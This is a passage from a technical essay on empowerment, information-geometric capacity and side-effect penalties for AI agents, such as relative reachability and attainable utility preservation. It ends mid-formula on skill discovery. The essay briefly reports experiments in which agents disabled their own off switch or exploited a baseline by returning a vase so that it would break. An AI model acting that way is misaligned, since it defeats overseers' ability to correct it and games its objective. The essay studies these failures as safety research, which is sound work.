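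The errors need not be normal. Mattingly and colleagues consider an unfair coin that lands heads with probability s and an observer who sees m flips. The Fisher information is m/(s(1 − s)), which is largest near 0 and 1, where the number of heads varies least from one run to the next. A machine whose failure rate can be set from 0 to 10 percent therefore covers 3.2 times as much distance in the Fisher metric as one with an equally wide range of 45 to 55 percent.

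### Counting the states that sensors can tell apart

Suppose the agent can bring about any state in a reachable set R, and the sensor's errors are small and roughly normal. Let p(s) be the density with which the agent's choices spread the state over R. Since the errors are small, the readings are distributed almost like the states, and h(Z) is close to −∫ p log p ds. Once the action is known, only the sensor's error remains uncertain. Its entropy in state s is (n/2) log(2πe) − ½ log det G(s). Subtracting the average of this entropy gives

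I(A; Z) ≈ ∫ over R of p(s) log(√(det G(s)) / p(s)) ds − (n/2) log(2πe).

The integral is the average of a logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, an average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, which here is log ∫ √(det G) ds. The two are equal when p is proportional to √(det G). The maximum is therefore

capacity ≈ log ∫ over R of √(det G(s)) ds − (n/2) log(2πe).

*Information-Theoretic Bounds and Approximations in Neural Population Coding* (2016) derives the formula this way for populations of nerve cells, and *Capacity Analysis of Molecular Communications with Ratio Shift Keying Modulation* (2022) uses the one-dimensional version for chemical signals.

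The integral is the volume of R in the information-geometric metric. In one dimension, the second term amounts to dividing the length by √(2πe), about 4.13, so the capacity is the logarithm of the number of states the sensor can distinguish, counting one state for every 4.13 standard deviations. This matches the rule for finite worlds, where empowerment is also the logarithm of a count.

Statisticians reached the same result by asking how much they can learn about an unknown quantity s from data z, which consist of m repeated measurements. Repetition multiplies G by m, as does dividing a normal error by √m, so plentiful data correspond to small noise. Statisticians call the density proportional to √(det G) *Jeffreys' prior*. Clarke and Ghosal trace its optimality to work by Ibragimov and Hasminsky in 1973, and credit Bernardo (1979) with recognizing that the capacity is the fastest rate at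 which a statistician can learn on average. *Jeffreys' prior is asymptotically least favorable under entropy risk* (Barron and Clarke, 1995) treats the same limit. Berger, Bernardo and Sun credit Barron and Clarke with conditions under which the result holds for several unknowns at once.

If the sensor's error is 0.01 everywhere, the earlier intervals [1, 3] and [10, 13] are 200 and 300 standard deviations long. If the error is 1 percent of the state s, √G is about 100/s, and the lengths are about 110 and 26 standard deviations.

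| Standard deviation of the sensor's error | Capacity of [1, 3] | Capacity of [10, 13] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 everywhere | 3.88 nats (48 states) | 4.28 nats (73 states) |
| 1 percent of the state | 3.28 nats (27 states) | 1.85 nats (6 states) |

Describing the states by ln x instead of x changes none of these numbers. The ranking reverses between the rows because they use different sensors.

Capacity can also rank reachable sets that have no volume, such as those of the robot that slides 2 metres but cannot turn and the robot that turns through 1 radian but cannot slide. If the sensor errors have standard deviations of 1 centimetre and 1 degree, the sliding robot's range spans 200 standard deviations and the turning robot's spans 57. Their capacities are 3.88 and 2.63 nats, whatever units we use for distance and angle. If the compass is accurate to a tenth of a degree instead, the turning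 robot has a capacity of 4.93 nats and ranks first.

### Where the formula fails

The small-noise formula can fail badly when the noise is large. For a single flip of Mattingly and colleagues' coin, the range of s from 0 to 1 has length π, so the formula gives ln(π/4.13), or −0.27 nats, which is impossible because information cannot be negative. The true capacity is ln 2, which the agent achieves by choosing between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails.

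Mattingly and colleagues also explain that, with a finite amount of data, the best distribution almost always consists of a finite number of separate points. In *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems*, Abbott and Machta (2017) derive that, on an interval L standard deviations long with normal errors, the number of points grows as L^(4/3). *Super-Linear Growth of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support for the Amplitude-Constrained AWGN Channel* (2025) also finds that the number grows faster than the interval. On a long interval, neighbouring points are therefore too close for the sensor to separate reliably. The "number of states that can be told apart" is thus an effective number, not a count of states that the agent could always identify correctly.

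A more serious problem arises when the reachable set is long in some directions and extremely thin in others. Suppose one set measures 400 by 0.05 standard deviations and another measures 8 by 8. Their areas are 20 and 64, so the second ranks higher by volume. But an agent with the first set can transmit about 4.6 nats along the long side alone, while an agent with the second can transmit less than 3 nats in total. The short side of the first set adds almost nothing to the capacity but multiplies the area by 0.05.

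Mattingly and colleagues raise this objection to Jeffreys' prior. In many scientific models, a few combinations of parameters have clear effects on the data, and many others have effects too small to detect. The undetectable combinations still contribute a factor to the volume, and that factor can vary enormously from place to place. Abbott and Machta mention factors from 10⁻³ to 10⁻³⁰. Capacity does not have this defect, because it behaves like a volume only if the set is many standard deviations wide in every direction.

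If one reachable set contains another and the same sensor observes both, the larger set has at least as much capacity, because the agent can confine itself to the smaller set. This comparison requires no approximation. When neither set contains the other, which one has more capacity can depend on the sensor. In one dimension √G is roughly 1/σ(s), so varying the sensor's precision across states can produce any smooth density.

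### Scoring a pendulum

Researchers who compute empowerment in continuous spaces often test their methods on a pendulum with a motor at the pivot. Its state is an angle and an angular speed. The motor is usually too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent must swing it back and forth to bring it upright. An agent that always moves towards higher empowerment often does bring it upright, without being instructed to.

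Jung and colleagues simulate a pendulum 1 metre long with a mass of 1 kilogram. The motor can exert five different torques, up to 5 newton-metres, about half of what it would need to hold the pendulum horizontal. The agent looks three steps of 0.2 seconds ahead, which gives 5³ = 125 action sequences. The simulation is deterministic, so they add normal noise with a variance of 0.01 in each coordinate, equivalent to standard deviations of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) and 0.1 radians per second. They draw 200 random outcomes for each sequence to estimate how much the outcomes of different sequences overlap. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm then repeatedly shifts probability towards the sequences whose outcomes are most distinguishable from the others, until the mutual information between sequence and outcome stops growing.

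The agent swings the pendulum up and balances it, almost as directly as a controller designed for that task. Jung and colleagues show the path but no map of the scores, though they explain how the noise affects such a map. If the noise is too small compared with the distance between outcomes, every outcome counts as distinct and nearly every state gets the maximum score, ln 125 (4.83 nats). If it is too large, outcomes become hard to tell apart. Jung and colleagues chose the noise, the horizon and the step size for each task by trial and error, using a noise variance of 0.001 for a simulated bicycle.

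In another experiment, the agent had to learn how the pendulum moves using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts outcomes and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The agent behaved consistently after three practice episodes, while a standard learning method needed between 23 and 165, depending on how finely it divided the state space. But an uncertain prediction looks like noise, so a poorly understood state would receive a low empowerment score even if the agent had great control there. Jung and colleagues offset this by adding a bonus for uncertainty, which also encourages exploration.

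Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, replace the random sampling with a linear approximation. Near each state, the final reading is

Z = TA + noise,

where the matrix T describes how small pushes change the outcome. The noise has a variance of 1 in each coordinate, and the average squared size of the pushes, summed over the steps, is at most P. They call P the power, although it is not power in the physical sense. The singular values λᵢ of T are the factors by which the system amplifies pushes in independent directions. The capacity is the largest value of

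Σ ½ log(1 + λᵢ²Pᵢ), with P₁ + P₂ + … = P.

(Salge and colleagues write λᵢ without the square, which is correct only if λᵢ is the squared factor.) This cuts the time to compute a whole map from days to under a second.

The formula connects empowerment to the ellipsoids of linear control. When P is large, empowerment approaches ½ log det(TTᵀ) plus a constant, which is the logarithm of the ellipsoid's volume. When P is small, the agent puts all its effort into the most responsive direction, so empowerment depends only on the ellipsoid's longest axis. Suppose the squared factors are 9 and 0.1 in one state and 2 and 2 in another. With P = 1, the capacities are 1.15 and 0.69 nats. With P = 100, they are 3.96 and 4.62, which reverses the ranking. Only the ratio of P to the noise variance matters, so reducing the sensor's error to a tenth would have the same effect as this hundredfold increase in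 P.

For a weak motor, the map has low scores around the hanging position and high scores at the upright position and along a path leading to it. In the main example, the scores range only from 0.20 to 0.33 bits. Because every score is below one bit, no state lets the agent reliably signal even a single yes or no, so the small-noise formula would be useless here.

Salge and colleagues then vary the power and the length of the time step. Depending on the combination, the pendulum comes to rest upright, keeps swinging or rotating, or never leaves the bottom. With steps of 0.7 seconds, raising the power creates a ridge of high scores around the hanging position, and the agent stays there. They suggest this may reflect a real change, because a strong motor can move the pendulum to any state without first building up a swing.

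However, the advantage of the hanging position seems to come from the long time steps. The model moves the pendulum in four straight-line jumps, without accounting for how gravity's pull changes during each jump. For a pendulum 1 metre long, the model's ellipse of reachable states has 1.9 times the area at the hanging position that it has at the upright one. If we instead solve the linearized equation of motion exactly near each position, for small pushes that each last 0.7 seconds, the upright ellipse is about 400 times as large as the hanging one. The upright position then scores higher at every level of power, because the effects of different pushes spread apart when the pendulum is upright and come back together when it hangs. A strong motor might still make the hanging position equally good, but we can't tell from an approximation that assumes small pushes.

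The choice of sensor also changes the map. In another test, Salge and colleagues keep the pendulum, motor and horizon the same, divide the angle into 36 bins, and vary the agent's speed sensor. Without a speed sensor, the map is a simple wave that depends only on the angle. With two speed bins, one for each direction of motion, it becomes more complicated. With 20 speed bins, it resembles the map from Jung and colleagues' method.

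*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) also uses a linear approximation, but computes it along the path the pendulum would follow without control, in one-millisecond steps. The horizon is half a second, and the observation error is a standard normal variable. The score is highest when the pendulum is upright and at rest. With a torque limit of only 1 newton-metre, the agent takes about 13 seconds to bring the pendulum to that state.

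Tiomkin and colleagues explain the peak with *Lyapunov exponents*, the rates at which small disturbances grow over time. Near the upright position of a 1-metre pendulum, a disturbance in the fastest-growing direction becomes about 4.8 times as large in half a second, so a tiny push now makes a visible difference later. They show that empowerment belongs to the same family of quantities as these exponents, but includes only disturbances that the agent can cause. They also halve the time step repeatedly and find that the scores of three test states converge. This rules out errors caused by long steps, but it doesn't test other horizons, noise levels or sensors.

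### Which errors count

The upright position scores high because it amplifies the motor's effects before the sensor adds its error. Suppose instead that the sensors are perfect, and that each push differs from the command by a random error of variance N. The upright pendulum then amplifies the motor's errors exactly as much as its commands. In the linear model, with n directions in which the controls can move the state, the capacity becomes

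(n/2) log(1 + P/(nN)),

which is the same for every state. The upright and hanging positions tie, and an agent that seeks high empowerment has no reason to move. Robot arms showed a similar tie: every ellipsoid has the same volume in the metric that the arm itself provides.

A map with a peak at the top therefore assumes that at least some of the error comes from the sensors. Tiomkin and colleagues allow for both disturbances to the motion and errors in observation, and they say that the observation error effectively sets the resolution. One could measure both on a real pendulum, but whoever builds a simulation has to choose them.

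If the noise is assumed rather than measured, the result can again depend on the choice of units. Jung and colleagues assume a variance of 0.01 in every coordinate, which gives G = 100 times the identity matrix, a constant multiple of the Euclidean metric. This treats a difference of 1 radian as equal to a difference of 1 radian per second. If a programmer switched to degrees and degrees per second but kept the variance at 0.01, the assumed errors would shrink from 5.7 to 0.1 degrees in angle and from 5.7 to 0.1 degrees per second in speed. Salge and colleagues convert unequal errors to equal ones before they compute the capacity, which is the right way to handle measured noise. But they assume a variance of 1 for their pendulum, and the size of the error this represents depends on the units.

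The limit on the pushes involves a similar choice. Like the metric on effort for a robot arm, it determines which combinations of pushes take equal effort. In their review, Salge and colleagues acknowledge that they limited the average square of the pushes because this makes the problem solvable. A fixed range, such as the accelerations that an arm's motor can produce, would often be more realistic.

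### Measured noise and chosen weights

One defence of the information-geometric metric is that noise is a measurable fact about an agent, whereas the weights in a task-weighted metric have to be chosen. Two laboratories that test the same gyroscope should find the same error, and they can repeat the test if they disagree. No such test can settle how many metres of travel are worth a quarter turn, which is the kind of judgement that choosing weights requires. Jung and colleagues note that noise is a natural assumption for a physical robot.

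This is a strong reply if the question is how much control an agent has that it can detect. For a robot with known motors and sensors, that amount, measured in nats, is as objective as the robot's weight.

But an agent rarely has just one level of noise. A stationary robot can average its readings, and averaging 100 independent readings reduces the error to a tenth. Abbott and Machta regard a million repetitions of an experiment as a different experiment, equivalent to one with a much more precise instrument. If the errors are already small and averaging shrinks them all by the same factor, full-dimensional sets keep their ranking. For example, the intervals [1, 3] and [10, 13] differ by ln 1.5, or 0.41 nats, whether the constant error is 0.01 or 0.001.

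When two reachable sets have different dimensions, their ranking by capacity can reverse as errors shrink. Suppose one robot can move along a 10-metre line and another can move anywhere in a square with 10-centimetre sides. With errors of 1 centimetre, the first has a capacity of about 5.5 nats and the second less than 3.3. With errors of a tenth of a millimetre, the capacities are about 10.1 and 11.0. Both grow without limit as the errors vanish, but the second grows twice as fast. A perfect sensor would give both robots infinite capacity, so eliminating the errors would not produce a final ranking by amount of room.

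It is also unclear whose sensors should count. Empowerment normally uses the agent's own, so a pilot whose altimeter fails loses empowerment even though the aircraft can still reach the same altitudes. Salge and colleagues' review describes an experiment in which simulated evolution arranged an agent's sensors to maximize its empowerment on a grid with a marker at the centre. Agents that started near the centre evolved sensors that roughly located the marker in two dimensions, while those that started far away evolved sensors that mainly detected direction. The better sensors raised empowerment without changing how the agent could move.

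That makes sense if power includes the ability to notice one's own effects. If power means the ability to change the world, an outside observer with a single instrument may be a better judge, but then someone has to choose the instrument. The sensor with an error of 0.01 and the sensor with an error of 1 percent are both realistic, and they rank the two intervals in opposite orders. Measuring each sensor's accuracy doesn't determine which one to use when comparing two agents.

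Even if everyone agrees on the sensor, the metric counts differences that may not matter to anyone. A dial with 1,000 readable positions that controls nothing else gives its owner 6.9 nats of empowerment, while a switch that locks or unlocks the only fire exit in a theatre gives 0.69. Ji and colleagues' theorem shows that such mismatches between distinguishability and usefulness can be arbitrarily large. One could give the fire exit more weight, but the reason would have to come from what happens in a fire, not from any property of the sensor.

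## Side-effect penalties that compare what can still be reached

A robot that carries a box across a room may break a vase on the way. If its reward depends only on the box, it has no reason to avoid the vase. Researchers call such damage a *side effect*. Since nobody can list every side effect in advance, some researchers have proposed a general penalty for making states unreachable. Breaking the vase rules out every later state in which the vase is whole. These penalties compare two reachable sets state by state, not just by size, so some of the results are the same in any coordinates. The amount of the penalty, however, can depend on both a measure of volume and a distance.

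### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from the reachability R(x; y) of a state y from a state x. In the simplest version, this is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from x to y. If nothing happens by chance, it is 1 when the agent can reach y and 0 when it cannot. A discounted version uses γᴺ instead, where N is the number of steps the trip takes and γ is slightly less than 1, so distant states count as less reachable. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability in the current state s, compared with a baseline state s′:

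d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ over y in S of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Here S is the set of all states and |S| is the number of states. The maximum prevents newly reachable states from offsetting lost ones. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus β times the penalty, where β sets how much side effects matter.

Suppose a room contains two vases and nothing else that can change. There are four states, and an agent that has broken nothing can reach all of them. If it breaks the first vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5.

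The baseline represents what would have happened otherwise, and a poor choice creates bad incentives. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state, agents in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. They then tried the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Their preferred baseline omits only the agent's latest action, and they project both the actual and baseline states forward to capture delayed effects. This baseline can still fail when, for example, an agent is driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee on the seats.

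In another experiment, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can later push it back. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because even after pushing the box back, the agent ends up on the other side of it. An older penalty, which measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline state, therefore takes its maximum value on both routes, and agents trained with it chose the corner. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the corner route, which makes many more states unreachable. Agents trained with this penalty took the longer route almost every time, whichever baseline Krakovna and colleagues used.

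### Averaging over a continuum

The formula weights each of the |S| states equally. In a continuous state space, the sum becomes an integral, and someone has to decide how much weight each region gets.

In a hypothetical workshop, the state consists of a trolley's position, from 0 to 10 metres, and an oven's temperature, from 0 to 100 degrees. At the baseline, the agent can reach every combination. Action A blocks the track, so the trolley can't go past 5 metres. Action B damages the oven, so it can't get hotter than 55 degrees. If nothing happens by chance and we don't discount, the penalty is the share of the state space that the agent can no longer reach. With equal weight for every metre and every degree, the penalty is 0.5 for A and 0.45 for B, so an agent that has to do one of them chooses B.

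Changing units does not affect these shares, but changing weights does. If each degree above 55 counts more than 1.22 times as much as each degree below it, B gets the larger penalty. Such a weight would be easy to justify in a workshop that melts wax at 60 degrees.

A further problem is that an unbounded space has no uniform probability distribution. Suppose the track extended forever in both directions. If we averaged over the positions from −M to M, the penalty for losing 5 metres of track would be 5/(2M), which approaches zero as M grows. The designer must either cut off the space somewhere or give distant states less weight. A bell-shaped density would work, but its centre and width would affect which losses matter.

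### Almost reaching a state

Reachability also needs a new definition if the agent's movements are noisy. The chance of landing on one exact state is then typically zero, both at the baseline and after any action, so the penalty would be zero no matter what the agent destroyed.

Krakovna and colleagues offer a variant in an appendix, for state spaces so large that an agent may only be able to reach states similar to a given one. It defines R(x; y) as the highest value that the average of

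e^(−δ(z, y))

can approach in the long run, where z is the agent's state and δ is some distance between states. An agent that can settle exactly at y scores 1. One that can get no closer than a distance of 1 scores 0.37, and at a distance of 3 the score is only 0.05.

To apply this to the workshop, let δ be the difference in position plus the difference in temperature, each in its given unit, and ignore noise. After action A, the closest the agent can get to a state with the trolley at x, beyond 5 metres, is a state with the trolley at 5 metres and the same temperature. The distance is x − 5, so reachability falls from 1 to e^(−(x−5)). States with the trolley at 5 metres or less lose nothing. The average loss is therefore

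(1/10) ∫ from 5 to 10 of (1 − e^(−(x−5))) dx = (5 − 1 + e^(−5))/10 ≈ 0.401.

By the same steps, an action that removes the last ℓ units from a coordinate with a range of L units costs

(ℓ − 1 + e^(−ℓ))/L.

For action B, ℓ is 45 and L is 100, which gives a penalty of 0.440. If we record position in centimetres, action A's ℓ becomes 500 and its L becomes 1,000, so its penalty rises to 0.499.

| How reachability is measured | Action A (track) | Action B (oven) | Cheaper action |
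|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness, position in metres | 0.401 | 0.440 | A |
| Nearness, position in feet | 0.470 | 0.440 | B |
| Nearness, position in centimetres | 0.499 | 0.440 | B |
| Exact arrival, any unit | 0.500 | 0.450 | B |

An agent that measures position in metres blocks the track to spare the oven, while one that uses feet or centimetres damages the oven to spare the track. The difference comes from the −1 in the formula, which counts states just past the new limit as almost reachable and so reduces the loss by about one unit of position. That reduction is a tenth of the track in metres but only a thousandth in centimetres. Blocking the track (A) gets the larger penalty if the unit is shorter than about 60 centimetres.

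The distance-based version can handle unbounded spaces, because reachability falls off so quickly outside the reachable set that we can integrate the loss over the whole plane and get a finite penalty without dividing by anything. But the ranking still depends on the unit. In metres, the penalty is 510 for A and 540 for B. In centimetres, it is 51,000 for A and 45,090 for B.

The unit determines how good a substitute a nearby state is considered to be. A trolley that stops half a metre short may be fine for unloading bricks but useless for drilling a hole. The distance should therefore reflect the job, as task-weighted metrics for robot arms do.

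### Equal size, different options

A power score compares only the sizes of two reachable sets. When an action replaces one reachable set with another, the drop in volume is the volume of the lost states minus that of the gained states. Relative reachability, in its exact form, counts only the lost states.

In the two-vase example, an agent that has broken only the first vase can reach two states, and so can an agent that has broken only the second, so both have one bit of empowerment. Yet if we take the second agent's state as the baseline, the first agent's penalty is 0.25, because it can no longer reach the state in which only the second vase is broken. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with the sushi restaurant. If the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, which would then break, its empowerment could stay the same, and a penalty on lost empowerment would then not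 count the broken vase.

In a continuum, an action might change the trolley's range from 0–10 metres to 5–15 metres. A power score based on length does not change, but the agent has lost the first 5 metres. If every state that was reachable at the baseline is still reachable, the exact penalty is zero under any density. If the agent has lost an open region of states, the penalty is positive under any density that gives every open region some weight. However, whether the new range is larger or smaller than the old one depends on the density.

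Some comparisons between actions also hold for any weights and any distance. If one action leaves everything reachable that another does, and possibly more, its penalty is no higher. Limiting the trolley to 4 metres therefore gets a penalty at least as high as limiting it to 5. Actions A and B can't be compared this way, because only A leaves the hot oven reachable and only B leaves the far end of the track reachable.

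A penalty that counts only losses does not discourage an agent from gaining power. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable their own off switch. With the baseline in which the agent never acts, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents also penalized for gains did not. But penalizing gains also discourages useful changes, such as repairing the oven so that it can get hotter.

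### Weights from people

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care much more about some states than others. They suggest giving each state a weight in the sum and learning the weights from human feedback.

Naiff and Goel (2023) explain in *Low-impact agency* why some such step is unavoidable. Suppose an AI's actions slightly disturb the Earth's motion, so that in a billion years the planets will be far from where they would otherwise have been. If we measure impact by the mass that moves, killing every human is trivial in comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of impact has to reflect what people care about. However, these penalties were appealing partly because avoiding large changes might be easier to specify than the full range of human values. That advantage shrinks as the weights have to capture more of those values.

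In a continuum, rating individual states is not enough to determine how to weight them. Even if people consider every state of the workshop equally important, we still don't know whether to spread the weight evenly over the trolley's position or over its square. We would have to ask about regions, for example whether it is worse to lose the far half of the track or the top 45 degrees of the oven's range. Enough answers of this kind would determine a density. For the distance-based version, people would also have to say which states are acceptable substitutes for which.

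How far such lessons carry over is also uncertain. Krakovna and colleagues expect the result to depend on the variety of situations in which people give feedback. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that agents in four simulated domains learned efficiently which side effects to avoid, using several forms of feedback.

### Goals instead of states

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the states in the sum with a set of reward functions. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, explains the idea: an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many random goals will, one hopes, also keep its ability to pursue the goal that its designers should have given it. With n auxiliary reward functions, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

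(λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the severity of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect from the i-th function if it took action a and then pursued that function as well as possible. The absolute value penalizes gains as well as losses.

Once the list of reward functions is fixed, the penalty needs neither a density nor a distance on states. Each state keeps its reward however it is described, so relabelling the states doesn't change the Q-values. In the workshop, suppose one reward is the trolley's position as a fraction of 10 metres and another is the oven's temperature as a fraction of 100 degrees. For simplicity, we can replace each Q-value with the highest reward the agent can eventually hold. Action A lowers this value from 1 to 0.5 for the trolley reward, and B lowers it from 1 to 0.55 for the oven reward. With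 λ = 1, the penalties are 0.25 for A and 0.225 for B, whether the trolley's position is measured in metres or centimetres.

But the ranking now depends on which functions are in the list. If we add a third function, which pays 1 when the oven is above 60 degrees and 0 otherwise, A's penalty becomes 0.167 and B's becomes 0.483. Drawing the functions at random doesn't avoid the choice. To draw random smooth functions on a continuum, we have to specify how fast they vary with position and with temperature, which amounts to comparing metres with degrees.

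Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) prove in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that if an agent can travel with certainty between two states in at most k steps each way, the values of those states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for any reward function between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.97, as in their experiments, the bound for k = 1 is 1, while values can be as high as 33. Easily reversible actions therefore incur only a small penalty, whatever goals are on the list. The proof doesn't apply in a continuous state space with noise, because an agent there can't return to an exact state with certainty.

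### Future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) start from the premise that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They give the agent an extra reward for being able to complete a future task, which is to reach a goal state drawn uniformly from all states.

The future-task reward alone would give the agent a reason to save the sushi, since some future tasks might involve it. The method therefore adds an imaginary second agent, which starts from the state that a default policy, such as doing nothing, would have produced. The first agent receives the reward for a future task only once both agents have reached the goal, so it gains nothing by keeping a goal reachable that would have become unreachable under the default policy.

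In a deterministic world, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline. Drawing goal states uniformly means averaging over states, so in a continuous space someone must still decide what "uniform" means and how close to a goal counts as reaching it. However, people may find it easier to say which tasks they might want done than to assign weights to states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of tasks from human feedback, but leave this for later work.

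In tests on four small grid puzzles, an exact version of the method avoided all side effects in three but ran out of memory on the fourth, which had three boxes. A neural-network version could handle all four but was less reliable.

| Puzzle | Side effects per episode, no penalty | Side effects per episode, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes, two coins | 2 | 0.53 |
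| Three boxes, three coins | 3 | 1.04 |

To train the network, Krakovna and colleagues drew goals from a store of 100 states that the agent had visited, so in practice they averaged over the agent's own experience rather than over all states. That average doesn't depend on coordinates, but it does depend on the agent's behaviour. An agent that had never visited a state with the oven above 55 degrees would have no goals that action B put out of reach.

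### Learned encodings in a larger world

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid come alive or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent earns points for creating some patterns and removing others, and it may destroy fragile green patterns in the process. They warn that reachability is particularly hard to use when the cells also change at random, because the agent then almost never sees the same state twice.

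They needed a distance even to score the damage. Their score compares the green cells with those that would have been there if the agent had done nothing, and adds up the changes needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving a cell by m squares adds tanh(m/5), which is 0.20 for one square and 0.96 for ten. Creating or deleting a cell adds 1. They call this measure "somewhat ad hoc", although it has sensible features, such as adding little for small movements.

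Turner and colleagues applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, which has billions of states. They let an agent explore at random and collected 100,000 images of the grid. They used these images to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to reconstruct the image. Their code was a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. The table compares the resulting agents with agents trained by the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

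| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about equal |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create patterns amid random growth | 39% | 11% higher |

Agents with a simpler penalty, based on how many cells differed from the starting state, caused less damage than agents with this method in two of the static tasks but earned less reward. In tasks with random growth, the agents with the simpler penalty usually earned no reward.

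Turner and colleagues were surprised that one auxiliary reward was enough. They suspect that destroying patterns makes many different goals harder at once, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. If so, the choice of goals would matter much less in practice than it does in the workshop. Other results from the same experiments count against this explanation. When they replaced the autoencoder with a random projection of the image, side effects fell by 48 percent in the task with random growth but hardly at all in some others. Longer codes tended to increase side effects, and using four or eight auxiliary rewards also worked poorly. Longer codes were harder to learn from, so the single-number code may have succeeded partly because it was easy to learn from.

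An encoding also affects which differences count. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce images, so a one-number code tends to follow whatever changes the images most. It may therefore miss a hairline crack that ruins a vase but changes very few pixels.

SafeLife is large but made of discrete cells. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) also experimented in continuous environments. They train a function h of the state to increase as much as possible over time while an agent acts at random. Irreversible changes tend to raise h, while reversible ones leave it unchanged on average, and the agent receives a penalty whenever h rises. In their experiments, breaking a hundred vases raised h about a hundred times as much as breaking one.

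This method requires no explicit distance between states, but h depends on whose behaviour it learns from. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of a craftsman who repairs broken pottery. If h were trained on the craftsman's work, it might place broken pots earlier in time than whole ones. They use random actions because these rarely repair anything, but they also explore complicated environments poorly.

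### Recent work and the return to reversibility

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends attainable utility preservation to agents that can't observe the whole state. The one-step version takes a finite list of auxiliary utilities, computes the expected value of each under the agent's beliefs before and after an action, and averages the absolute changes. One of the utilities might be whether the off switch still works. Nayebi proves that, under certain conditions, an optimal agent keeps this penalty at zero. The proof does not require a particular list, but the penalty protects only what the list covers, so if every item concerned the trolley, the agent could ruin the oven without penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) also averages over several value functions, but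 counts only the losses.

Much of the other recent work addresses the narrower question of whether the agent can undo what it did. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trained a classifier to predict this in continuous simulations, using supplied labels for states such as an object on the floor or a running robot on its back. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that a classifier trained only on an agent's own behaviour can mistake reversible actions for irreversible ones if the agent rarely goes back. It replaces the classifier with a running estimate from experience.

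*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) saves and restores the simulator's state to test whether a simulated robot can recover from a given state. This can't be done in the physical world, so the paper also tests whether camera images can show if a state is recoverable. A simple linear readout from a pretrained vision model identified irrecoverable states accurately, but asking a vision-language model directly was almost useless. The visual detectors did not generalize well to structurally different cases.

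For AI agents that operate software, people can specify in advance how reversible each action is. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which cites relative reachability as a precedent, proposes that software tools declare this for each of their actions. *POLAR* (2026) computes a score between 0 and 1 from annotated weights and lowers it when an action can be compensated for only at a loss.

A penalty that checks only whether an action can be undone avoids averaging over states, but it treats breaking one vase the same as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability was meant to fix this weakness. In a continuous state space, the check also needs a tolerance, because no robot puts a cup back in exactly its old position. If the tolerance is one unit, a cup that ends up 5 centimetres away counts as restored when distance is measured in metres but not when it is measured in centimetres.

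## Robots that learn skills by travelling far in a chosen metric

Distance can also serve as a reward. In *unsupervised skill discovery*, a robot practises without any task, and a program rewards it for learning behaviours, called *skills*, that take it to states that are far apart and easy to distinguish. Before each episode, the program draws a short list of numbers, z, which selects the skill to practise. A neural network then chooses the robot's movements based on its state and z. A second controller can later combine the skills to carry out tasks.

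The metric determines what counts as far, and so which skills the robot learns. Three methods from 2022 and 2023, all with Seohong Park as first author, share most of their objective but use different metrics, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment on the choice of metric.

### Why telling states apart is not enough

Many earlier methods maximize the information that the robot's state carries about z, a quantity closely related to empowerment. DIAYN (short for "Diversity Is All You Need") trains a second network to predict z from the state, and rewards the robot when the prediction is good. As with empowerment, the distance between states doesn't matter once the second network can tell them apart. If a four-legged robot lifts one leg slightly for one skill and a different leg for the next, the second network can predict z perfectly, and walking would earn the robot no extra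 reward.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, measured how far several simulated robots ended up from their starting states. For two of the robots, DIAYN and a related method, DADS, changed the state less than random movements did.

### One objective, three metrics

All three of Park's methods train a function φ that turns a state into a list of numbers as long as z. An episode that goes from state s₀ to state s_T earns the reward

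(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z,

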